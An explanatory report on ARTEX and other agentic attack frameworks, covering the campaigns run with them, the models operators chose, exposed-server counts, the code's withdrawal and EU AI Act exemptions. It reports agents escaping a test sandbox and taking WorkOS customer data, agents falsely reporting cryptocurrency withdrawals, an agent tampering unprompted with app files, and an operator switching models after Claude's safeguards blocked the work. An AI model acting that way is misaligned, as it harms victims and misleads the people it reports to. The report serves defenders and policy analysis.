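According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), ARTEX's author described it on GitHub as a tool for personal learning, code research and local technical checks. The author also told users not to try it on live systems, but attackers could ignore that instruction.

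### How ARTEX works

ARTEX is a harness, so the operator first has to connect it to a model, then name a target and set a goal in ordinary language. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) summarises Microsoft's description of what happens next. One model breaks the goal into objectives the system can check. Planner agents choose lines of attack, and worker agents carry them out and report back. A reporter agent writes up whatever worked, with the steps to repeat it. The operator can follow this on a web dashboard and step in at any time.

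The workers mostly use existing security tools for jobs such as mapping a network or examining a website, and operators can add others. Autumn-27 previously wrote ScopeSentry, a widely used Chinese program that finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for flaws. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of ScopeSentry.

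The agents store what they learn in a shared graph, a set of linked records. If one worker finds a password, the others can use it, and a planner that has to abandon one route can look for another. In one intrusion by Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). That is 7,000 times the 200,000-token memory of Anthropic's research agent. Much of it was probably material that the agents reread at every step.

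An honest tester also has to keep the agents away from other people's systems. ARTEX has rules for this, but the software does not enforce them. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports a warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, that whether the agents stay within limits depends on the settings and the model.

While a security researcher was measuring how well ARTEX performed, an agent escaped its isolated test environment, broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that sells software to developers, and took customer data. The researcher came forward, deleted the data and shared it with nobody. The breach was an accident, but the agent did what a criminal's agent would have done.

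### The models operators chose

The best evidence about which models ARTEX operators use comes from Check Point, a security company that found ten ARTEX servers whose owners had left their full databases open to the internet. The databases held the operators' instructions, the agents' messages and the names of the models. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese models dominated and that DeepSeek's Flash family was the most common. Three of the servers also had American models set up.

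According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the FBI attributes DeepSeek Flash's popularity to its balance of abilities, its low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". The bureau may have no independent evidence for this. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* points out that the FBI alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. The FBI's explanation also closely matches Check Point's findings.

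Check Point saw safeguards interrupt the work only when an operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model and continued. ARTEX lets its user present an attack as an authorised test. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a Polish account of the study, reports that some models did not refuse when this was done. A real test involves the same requests, so the models had little basis for distinguishing the two.

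The operator probably had a less capable model after switching from Claude, but that matters little when an attacker gets in through a weak password, as often happened in these attacks.

Other ARTEX users made similar choices of models. The attacker in South Korea ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used two more models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's Claude Code. Vapor Panda also relied on DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

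These cases do not show that attackers needed DeepSeek's open weights, because many operators may have used its online service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that Vapor Panda ran models on its own equipment, which would have lowered its costs. If it did, using open weights would have kept any supplier from seeing its requests to those models.

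### Three campaigns

Accounts of ARTEX often confuse the organisations that attackers tried to breach with those they did breach. The table separates the two for the three best-known campaigns.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Sign-ins attempted | Intrusions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance, September to October | At least nine banks, perhaps not all by the same attacker | Not reported | Systems at two banks; full number unknown |
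| ConnectWise customers, October | More than 2,250 | At more than 2,250 customers; total number not reported | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda, October | More than 200 | Password guessing at 12 or more organisations; total number not reported | Nine, with about 130 more likely |

In South Korea, at least nine banks disclosed attacks from late September onwards or were named as targets in local media. CrowdStrike traced one campaign to a person who probably speaks Chinese and wanted money. This attacker got into one bank's loan-inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that 25,000 people were affected at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. Kookmin Bank reported 119. Together, these figures are close to the FBI's total of about 67,000 people. But The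 Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the attacker's identity, the full extent of the breaches or the amount of data taken.

Censys found that the attacker had left folders on their server open to anyone since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. The file names suggested that payment and gaming companies were also targets.

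ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft attributes the attack on customers of its Cloud Backup product to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Reports differ on the meaning of the FBI's figure of more than 2,250 affected customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes it as the number of customer environments the attack gave access to, but Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) describes it as the number where the attackers tried to sign in. The second description fits the other evidence better. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7% of those the attackers tried. The true share could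 be higher, because Huntress may not have seen every victim.

The figures for Vapor Panda differ because CrowdStrike gave two. Its written report said that the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, and that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. CrowdStrike then told the news site CyberScoop, with moderate confidence, that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports both figures. The often-repeated figure of 140 is 70% of 200.

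CrowdStrike has confirmed nine serious intrusions, in which Vapor Panda installed a backdoor (a hidden way to get back in), and thinks there were probably about 130 more. In the other cases, the attackers may have got in briefly and taken nothing, or the signs may have been misleading. The claim that Vapor Panda breached 140 organisations is plausible but goes further than CrowdStrike's evidence.

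A human operator directed Vapor Panda's agents in Chinese at important points, for example telling them to collect administrators' passwords and look for machines without CrowdStrike's security software. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agents a stolen copy of mail-server records from 2022, containing keys that apparently nobody had changed since. The agents used those keys to read mailboxes. Someone who downloaded ARTEX without the old records would have had to find another way in.

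### What ten exposed databases revealed

Check Point could follow three criminal campaigns from the first instruction to the result.

| What the operator wanted | Targets | Time | What the agents got | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple signing certificates | 10 websites | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates | 3 |
| Game accounts | 13 websites | About five days | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000 (estimate) |
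| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives | Four days | 230 security findings | No money |

In the first campaign, the operator wanted certificates that let people install iPhone apps from outside the App Store. The operator used two ARTEX consoles to attack ten grey-market sites that use such certificates, and mostly asked about progress and which site was closest to being breached. The agents broke in, searched for certificates, and checked each one's password, expiry date and status with Apple. Only three of more than 300 passed, but the operator did not have to test any by hand.

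Check Point estimates from DeepSeek's online prices that the models cost $700 to $1,500 for about 36 billion tokens. That is 2 to 4 cents per million tokens, or $230 to $500 per usable certificate. If both consoles ran day and night, each cost $1 to $2 an hour. ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 in 2025. The two systems did different work with different models, so these figures don't show which is more efficient, but they suggest that very few targets are now too expensive to attack.

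The game accounts were easier to steal because some of the 13 websites kept login data in files that anyone could reach over the internet. One of these files was 21.5 megabytes. About 3.3% of the sampled logins still worked, so the researchers estimated that roughly 6,000 Honor of Kings accounts were live.

In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages, or more than 1,700 for each security finding. They got into databases and found ways to run their own code on servers. In several cases they told the operator they had withdrawn cryptocurrency, but the operator's wallet showed a balance of zero and no transactions. The agents had sent requests to payment systems, received replies marked "success", and assumed the money had moved.

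ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake in 2025, when it took a server's "OK" as proof that it had logged in. In both cases the agent needed to check something other than the reply, and an operator who wants money still has to check the wallet. The certificate agents had clear tests to apply, so their results were more reliable.

Failure also cost very little: the cryptocurrency agents used 167.5 million tokens, or between $3 and $7 at the price implied by the certificate campaign. A person who spent four days on fruitless break-ins might give up or choose better targets, but this operator could afford to fail hundreds of times.

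The attacks harmed the victims more than they benefited the attacker. During a later attempt to reach a particular wallet, an agent found exposed keys to the storage a cryptocurrency service used for its iPhone apps. It worked out that it could replace those apps, altered a file and checked that the change had taken effect. Nobody had told it to tamper with software that other people would install. The original file was later restored, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

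Ten databases are a small sample, and all come from operators who failed to secure their own servers. The results are good evidence of what ARTEX can do with little supervision and cheap models, but not of its typical success rate.

### Agents that reported to Amazon

Amazon got its evidence from requests that ARTEX agents began sending to its decoy servers on 3 October. These servers, part of a network called MadPot, look like services that pass requests to AI models. The requests contained the agents' records of their campaigns, because a model needs the earlier work as input to choose the next step.

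The largest campaign searched for keys to AI models. The agents broke into exposed AI applications, copied the keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool, which provided model access for more searching. The operators told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and to grade each key by what it gave access to. The operators also forbade attacks on mainland China and on government websites. Another campaign used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

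Amazon's records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily break into all of them. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026), the company could not check every result the agents recorded. Such caution is reasonable, because the agents in Check Point's case recorded thefts that never happened. The instructions in Amazon's records are more reliable than the results, because they show what the operators asked for, whether or not the agents managed to do it.

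### Faster, but easier to notice

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX, the rate could exceed 1,500. The higher rate does not mean proportionally more break-ins, because agents use many of their commands on approaches that don't work.

The time from start to finish is a better guide. Microsoft saw an agent go from searching GitHub for keys to stealing data in five minutes, and saw Storm-0940 go from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The attackers did well in both cases. Kaspersky described a slower intrusion at an educational institution, where the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open attack framework. They broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing the agent, which then took three to four days to gain control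 of the main administrator accounts.

Agents outside ARTEX work just as quickly. On 3 December, Amazon described one that took 94 actions on a decoy server in under 13 minutes without a syntax error, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). It tried five ways to extract the fake data. Amazon did not connect the agent with ARTEX, so much of ARTEX's speed may come from the models it runs on.

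The attacks are easy to notice because they are so fast. In one password-guessing attack on Microsoft 365 accounts, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. Microsoft says that ARTEX does not hide its behaviour by default, and that its rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages stand out in network logs. Attackers can change their apparent address and other identifying details, so blocking known addresses is less useful than watching for this behaviour.

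The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion about agentic attack frameworks in general, writing on 24 November that they "trade stealth for speed" because they interact with nearly everything they find. It also warned that later frameworks might be quieter. In its report of 16 November, Google predicted stealthier, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

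The FBI accepts that ARTEX may set off alarms, but warns that defenders have little time to respond. The alarms help only if someone is watching for them. If an intrusion starts at midnight and takes three hours, staff who read the alert at nine in the morning see it six hours after the intrusion ended. A large bank with people on duty all night can act on the alerts in time, but a small company without them may not learn of the attack until its data goes on sale. At WorkOS, the monitoring did not flag the agent's activity at all.

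### Whether unskilled people can use it

The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says criminals with few resources have used it to carry out complicated attacks. Microsoft, however, found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and relies on tools and methods that testers already use.

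These findings are compatible because ARTEX chooses the next step for its user, so it can help a beginner a great deal without containing anything new to an expert. Experts mainly save time. CrowdStrike expects ARTEX to let small teams "quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

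The public evidence that ARTEX helps attackers operate at larger scale is better than the evidence that it helps beginners. Meyers described Vapor Panda as a sophisticated group before it adopted ARTEX. After adopting it, the group could pursue hundreds of organisations at the same time, and it moved into industries that CrowdStrike had not seen it target before, including pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and nuclear power.

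The operators Check Point described look more like the people the FBI has in mind, since they gave a goal and then asked for updates. Their short instructions show that they used little skill during the attack, but an expert who wanted to save time might have written the same ones. Someone also had to install ARTEX, connect a model and choose the targets.

The attacker in South Korea is equally hard to classify. In one session, they asked Claude to write a CV for a security researcher, which suggests some training. In another, they asked where people sell stolen Korean data, which an experienced data thief would probably know. ARTEX may have helped someone with technical knowledge take up a kind of crime that was new to them.

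South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records and mostly used ARTEX. The reports do not describe the suspects' skills, but if the suspects had little technical background, the case would support the FBI's view better than anything published so far.

Basic weaknesses in the targets probably matter as much as the attacker's ability. Check Point's agents often got in through weak passwords, missing access checks or files left in public view. Many other attacks linked to ARTEX also exploited simple weaknesses, such as known passwords or a missing second login step, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. A beginner could have exploited some of these weaknesses without AI, but would have had to find them first, whereas ARTEX can search for them at a thousand organisations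 unattended.

### CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI

CAIRN, an open-source system for solving problems with AI agents, has also become popular with hackers. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found CAIRN installations that their operators had left exposed, and watched several of them work. The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, had directed agents at more than 1,200 websites using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

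The agents got into more than 100 of the sites, or about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Chinese hacker used AI agents* (2026). The article relies on a Reuters report and spells the name "Carin". The victims included the farm machinery maker Deere and the kitchen appliance maker SharkNinja. SharkNinja told Reuters that the attack affected only a site with product-support information, so a breached website does not necessarily mean that the agents entered the company's internal network.

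Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' work. In one case, they searched public records for systems connected to their target, found a control panel and exploited a weakness in it to run commands. He told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that it was beyond an amateur running other people's tools. Google's researchers considered attackers' current use of such frameworks unsophisticated but effective. They and Fagerland may both be right, since an unsophisticated operator can run resourceful agents.

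HexStrike AI connects models to more than 150 security tools. In 2025, attackers on underground forums claimed to have used it on newly announced flaws in Citrix networking products within hours, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Google has since seen HexStrike AI in intrusions that it helped victims investigate. In the report that Infosecurity Magazine summarises, Google also names PentAGI among the frameworks that attackers increasingly use.

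Some attackers run several frameworks together. India's national cybersecurity agency warned in November that a group it calls Crafty Falcon had used ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI against financial and cryptocurrency organisations. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Censys also found ARTEX on the same servers as PentAGI, HexStrike AI and others. These operators may find that each tool catches things the others miss, in which case ARTEX adds something even for people who already have its rivals. Or they may just be trying everything that is free.

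### Defenders with the same tool

After the breach, WorkOS began testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX. The agent had found an old internal tool that accepted a predictable password meant for developers' own machines and did not limit how much data a user could take out. WorkOS has since cut its internal tools off from the internet and replaced the affected passwords and keys. A malicious user of ARTEX could have found the same weakness without reporting it.

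Other organisations probably use ARTEX in this way too. Censys says authorised testers may run some of the installations it found. Nobody has counted these testers, and scans for exposed servers will miss many of them because they have good reason to keep the console off the public internet.

Defenders can also study ARTEX itself. Google has deployed detection rules for it, and an independent researcher known as MalwareMustDie has released free ones. Access to the code should make such rules easier to write than rules for a private harness, but an attacker can avoid the simpler ones by altering their copy.

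WorkOS is the only company in these accounts known to have adopted ARTEX for defence, and it already had staff who could act on the findings. An organisation without such staff may get a long list of problems that go unfixed.

### What would have happened without publication

All these figures describe attacks with ARTEX, but they do not measure its marginal risk because the investigators could not observe what the same people would have done without it.

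Vapor Panda targeted about 200 organisations in 11 days using ARTEX. How many of those targets ARTEX added depends on what the group would have done without it. In an invented example, the group could have targeted 20 organisations in that time by hand or 150 with CAIRN, the best free alternative. ARTEX then added 180 targets if the group would otherwise have worked by hand, but only 50 if it would have used CAIRN. If CAIRN was in fact as good as ARTEX, ARTEX added none. CrowdStrike's evidence is consistent with all three possibilities.

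The timing weakly suggests that publishing ARTEX mattered. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and first saw it use AI tools for intrusions 12 weeks after ARTEX appeared. HexStrike AI, another free framework, had been available since the previous year but apparently had not interested the group. ARTEX may have been easier to use or more effective. But cheap models also improved during 2026, and an attacker waiting for a good enough model would have started at about the same time.

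Trends in attack counts have the same problem. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by adversaries using agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. ARTEX became widely known in October, which could explain much of the rise, but so could better models, other frameworks, or investigators who had just learned what to look for. Some attackers will also have switched to ARTEX from less visible tools that did the same work, and their attacks would look new in the statistics.

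Researchers could settle part of the question with a controlled test that runs ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI with the same model on the same practice network, as Lin and colleagues did with earlier harnesses. If ARTEX did no better than the others, its publication probably added little for anyone who knew about them. The test would not account for people who started attacking only because they learned from news reports that ARTEX existed, or for organisations that escaped an attack because someone had used ARTEX to find their weaknesses first.

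## ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI after their withdrawal

ARTEX's author withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, about ten weeks after publishing it. On 26 November, the security company ThreatBook withdrew the open version of CyberStrikeAI, the framework that Kaspersky had found in an intrusion at an educational institution. Both owners gave misuse as the reason. The withdrawals ended official updates but came too late to keep either tool from people who wanted it. Copies of both frameworks are still online, and about 90% of the ARTEX servers in the largest count appeared after the author removed the original.

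### What the owners withdrew

ARTEX's author announced on GitHub that the tool would become closed source, with no more public versions or support (quoted in Phillips, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, 2026). By then, users had forked it more than 12,000 times, according to a Datadog figure in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

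Most of those forks were probably idle. The security company Intezer searched internet scans for ARTEX consoles. Its figures, reported in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), imply that only 831 consoles had appeared by the time of the removal, or one for every 14 forks. The scans will have missed consoles behind firewalls, but copying a project on GitHub takes one click, and many people never run what they copy.

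A Chinese developer published CyberStrikeAI, the older of the two, in late 2025. It connects a language model to more than 100 security tools. In February 2026, Amazon reported that an attacker using Claude and DeepSeek had compromised over 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. The security company Team Cymru then found CyberStrikeAI on an IP address the attacker had used to scan for vulnerable firewalls, according to The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026). This links CyberStrikeAI to the campaign but does not show how many of the break-ins involved it.

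ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and kept the free version going for two months while selling a closed edition. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had over 1,300 forks before its removal and that independent forks are still available.

### Copies and paid versions

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub on the day the author removed the original. By 24 November, users had forked the translation more than 6,900 times, or nearly 150 times a day. If Datadog's figure is right, the original had averaged about 160 forks a day, so people kept copying ARTEX at almost the same rate after the withdrawal.

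Some of the copies have since become separate products. The security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX by late November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One of them, AntiFox, grew from a handful of exposed servers to around 200 within a week.

Attackers also began using ARTEX after its removal. Vapor Panda, the espionage group that targeted more than 200 organisations with it, started on 17 October, iTnews reports, nine days after the original was removed. The group may have downloaded the code before the removal or used a copy.

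Honest users who want ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI for free now have to trust a stranger's copy. ThreatBook warned people to question the safety of CyberStrikeAI forks. ThreatBook has an interest in giving that warning, but the danger is real. The Hacker News has reported on a ready-to-run ARTEX package that contained a backdoor.

ThreatBook also sells closed versions of both frameworks, called ARTEX Pro and CyberStrikeAI Pro. It says ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers. The FBI lists a commercial ARTEX PRO among the forms of the tool still in circulation, while Intezer counts ARTEX-Pro as a renamed fork. The name may therefore refer to both ThreatBook's product and copies unrelated to it.

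### Why the server counts differ

Four organisations have published counts of exposed servers, and the largest is almost six times the smallest. One of them, the Shadowserver Foundation, is a non-profit that scans the internet every day and shares the results with network owners. It describes its count in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
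|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Published 5 November | Machines exposing an ARTEX console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Early November | ARTEX consoles live and public at the time | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Early November | Systems that hosted ARTEX then or earlier | 2,557 |
| Shadowserver | 23 November | Exposed servers for 15 different frameworks | About 4,200 |
| Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | Every address that ever exposed an ARTEX console | 8,427 |

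Much of the gap comes from counting over different periods. Half of the consoles in Intezer's data stayed reachable for eight days or less. If 1,100 new consoles appeared every week and each lasted eight days, a scan on any one day would find about 1,260, but a seven-week total would reach 7,700. In practice, 1,458 consoles stayed reachable for a month or more, which raises the daily figure.

Shadowserver's total also covers more than ARTEX. On 22 November, ARTEX and AntiFox together made up three quarters of just under 3,700 servers, or about 2,800. Intezer saw about 4,200 ARTEX consoles over a whole week, a figure that matches Shadowserver's total only by coincidence.

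These figures count machines or internet addresses, not people. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that about 650 of the machines Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves around 815 that look separate. A single customer could have set up each block. Intezer counts internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new server counts twice. One framework can also shift the totals overnight, as when PentestCode tripled to over 600 servers on 23 November and accounted for most of that day's rise.

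### Exposed does not mean malicious

TechRadar described the Censys total as around 1,500 "malicious instances", but later in the same article reported that Censys had stressed that not all of them were malicious. Many belong to researchers and authorised testers, and some of the short-lived ones probably belong to people who read about ARTEX, tried it and lost interest.

Censys found that 155 of its 1,465 machines, or about 11%, also ran other software it classes as a threat. But that category includes Cobalt Strike, which authorised testers also use. Shadowserver looked at behaviour instead. Between 9 and 23 November, its decoy servers received traffic from more than 80 addresses running an attack framework, about 2% of the number exposed on a single day.

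The 2% is best read as a minimum. An attacker targeting a bank has no reason to touch a decoy, and agents can send their traffic through other addresses. ReversingLabs, a security company that analysed 184 copies of ARTEX from 11 forks, saw agents replace blocked addresses within minutes. Careful attackers also keep their consoles off the public internet, so none of these scans can find them. The number of people attacking others with ARTEX could therefore be much lower than the published counts or higher than all of them.

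### Whether the removal failed

The Hacker News reports that ARTEX spread faster after its removal, which was meant to slow it down. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

But ARTEX was already spreading fast before then. If fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, most of the 831 early ones must have appeared between the start of September and 7 October, at roughly 150 a week. The rate therefore rose at least fifteenfold while the original was still on GitHub, and about sevenfold more afterwards.

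Publicity is a likely cause of the later rise, because warnings that help defenders also let other people learn that a free tool exists and works. CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean attacks came out the day before the removal, so the effects of the report and the removal are hard to separate. The ConnectWise and Vapor Panda campaigns followed, and Infrawatch saw the number of servers climb sharply in early November, after a month of news about such attacks. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's public warning, the English translation was gaining a fork about every two minutes.

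Frameworks that nobody had withdrawn were also spreading. Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI in January and February 2026, and Shadowserver was finding around 500 a day in November, before ThreatBook's announcement. The two organisations used different methods, so the size of the increase is unreliable, but the number clearly rose. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency also said that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.

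The figures show that removal did not contain ARTEX, but ARTEX might have spread even faster if its original author had still been improving it. That author had already built a widely used scanning tool, and the people who maintain the forks may be less skilled. Nobody has yet compared the forks' quality with the original's.

CyberStrikeAI may provide a better test because Shadowserver was already counting its servers daily before the withdrawal, along with those of frameworks that remain available. If its count falls over the next few months while the others grow, the withdrawal probably made a difference. The comparison will still miss users who switch to another framework and carry on as before.

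### Whether to delete the copies

A person who hosts a copy of ARTEX told 404 Media that deleting it would remove the fixes but not the capability. This is true for anyone who already has the code. The fixes can also matter to other people's safety, because a maintained version could add firmer limits on where agents may go, which might prevent accidents like the breach at WorkOS.

However, when a maintainer makes the agents more reliable or adapts them to a new model, attackers benefit too. A maintained copy can also attract people who could not have used the old one. Of the consoles whose language Intezer could determine, 19% were in English. If the rest are similar, about 1,600 consoles are in English. The popular English translation did not exist before the removal. Some of the people running English consoles could have used the Chinese version, but probably not all.

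Deleting the popular copies would therefore do little to hinder capable groups. It might deter some casual users, but how many would depend on how easily they could find another copy. UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online* cites a TechCrunch report that dozens of copies were available on code-sharing sites.

### Selling only to verified firms

ThreatBook calls technology neutral but argues that only security teams should use the most advanced attack tools. It sells the closed frameworks only to companies it has verified, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company reserves the right to cut off customers who misuse them. ThreatBook can therefore refuse a buyer or revoke access later, which a publisher of free code cannot do.

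The arrangement does not affect anyone who is content with a free copy. It will matter only if the paid versions become much better than the forks, which is plausible because ThreatBook can pay people to improve its product. Small organisations that cannot afford the product, or cannot pass verification, have only the same forks that criminals use.

ThreatBook also benefits commercially, because each withdrawal removed a free competitor to something it sells. That doesn't make its safety argument wrong. But ThreatBook kept maintaining the free CyberStrikeAI for two months after buying it, even though the framework's link to the FortiGate attacks had been public since March.

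Verification also depends on whom the seller considers legitimate. CyberStrikeAI's original developer had dealings with Knownsec, a Chinese security company that had more than 12,000 internal documents leaked. DomainTools, which analysed the leak, called Knownsec a "state-aligned cyber contractor" that could support Chinese military and intelligence work. Such a company would pass a check that it is a real security business. Other countries have such contractors too, so limiting sales to verified firms may exclude criminals but not states.

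### What GitHub's rules allow

GitHub permits code that can be used for both research and attacks. Its 2021 policy bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware from it, but GitHub otherwise assumes that people who publish security tools mean well. GitHub wrote these rules after it removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email software and other researchers objected.

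The policy has an exception for rare cases of very widespread abuse, when a current attack uses GitHub to deliver an exploit or malware. Even then, GitHub usually responds by requiring people to sign in before they can see the code. GitHub says such restrictions are not meant to permanently remove a tool and all its copies.

Attackers have abused ARTEX widely, but the exception does not clearly cover it because they download the framework once and attack from their own servers. The owners, not GitHub, removed the two original projects. GitHub was still hosting the English translation of ARTEX on 24 November. The next day Microsoft, which owns GitHub, named six state-linked and criminal groups using the framework.

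A stricter policy that banned any tool attackers misuse would cover a large share of the programs professional testers rely on, including most of those ARTEX runs. GitHub could instead act on a few heavily abused projects and their popular forks. That would make the code harder to find, but someone would have to keep looking for renamed versions, of which there are already more than 130.

### The Cobalt Strike precedent

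Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, shows what a determined owner can do about misused copies. Its owner, Fortra, checks buyers before selling it, but criminals have used cracked copies for years, often to prepare ransomware attacks. In March 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, brought a case based partly on copyright and obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running those copies. In June 2024, a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 addresses to internet companies in 27 countries, and the companies took down 593 of the addresses within the week.

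Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains, and the average time from detecting a copy to taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. These figures come from Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, and a fall in copies does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Microsoft had reported in 2022, before the court order, that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free alternative. Censys still found Cobalt Strike on some ARTEX machines in November 2026.

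Fortra's reduction took two years, while ARTEX had been off GitHub for only eight weeks by early December, so it is too early to conclude that nothing can reduce its use. But ARTEX's author can't simply repeat what Fortra did, because the law applies differently. Anyone running a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike is infringing Fortra's copyright, and a hosting company can act on that alone. An open-source licence lets everyone copy, change and republish the code. The author can close later versions but generally can't withdraw permission for those already released. Copyright would help only against copies that break the licence, for example by removing a required notice. A trademark might force a fork to change its name, but not its function.

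Courts can order servers seized, and police can ask hosting companies to disconnect them, regardless of who owns the software, because breaking into a bank is a crime whichever tool the intruder uses. They would need evidence of an attack, though, since running ARTEX is legal in itself and many of the exposed consoles belong to researchers and testers.

A takedown that takes one to two weeks would also often come after the operator had moved, because half of the exposed ARTEX consoles disappear within eight days. The 2024 operation removed 593 addresses, about half the number of new ARTEX consoles that appear in a single week.

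Detection transfers more easily. Shadowserver sends network owners free daily reports of the frameworks it finds, and Intezer found the known ARTEX builds by the small browser-tab icon they all share. An operator who knows this can change the icon in a minute, but signs of the attack itself, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, last longer because they carry over from one fork to the next.

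ARTEX also needs a model, which Cobalt Strike did not. If many operators use DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek could look for ARTEX's characteristic requests and close the accounts sending them, whatever the code's licence. But this might also cut off authorised testers, and operators with enough hardware could run an open-weight model themselves.

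## The EU AI Act's exemption for freely published components

The owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew their code voluntarily, after attackers had already copied it. A law could instead give publishers duties before release. The EU's AI Act does this for some AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission says both sets of rules also apply to agents. But the Act has separate exemptions for free systems, free components and open models, and someone who publishes only a harness will usually have no duties under the Act.

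The EU amended the 2024 Act in July 2026. The amending text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the exemptions for free systems and open models unchanged but slightly amends the rules on components.

### Free systems

Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

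High-risk systems under the Act include safety parts of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Penetration testing is not a listed use. ThreatBook's paid ARTEX Pro can't use the open-source exemption, but it would probably have few obligations beyond those of the free version. Attack frameworks fall outside the Act mainly because it doesn't count them as high-risk, so abolishing the exemption would change little for them.

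The transparency rules are more relevant to OpenClaw, because it writes to people. Since 2 August 2026 they have applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content, including agents released under a free licence. But the rules are about telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and do not make the agent more secure.

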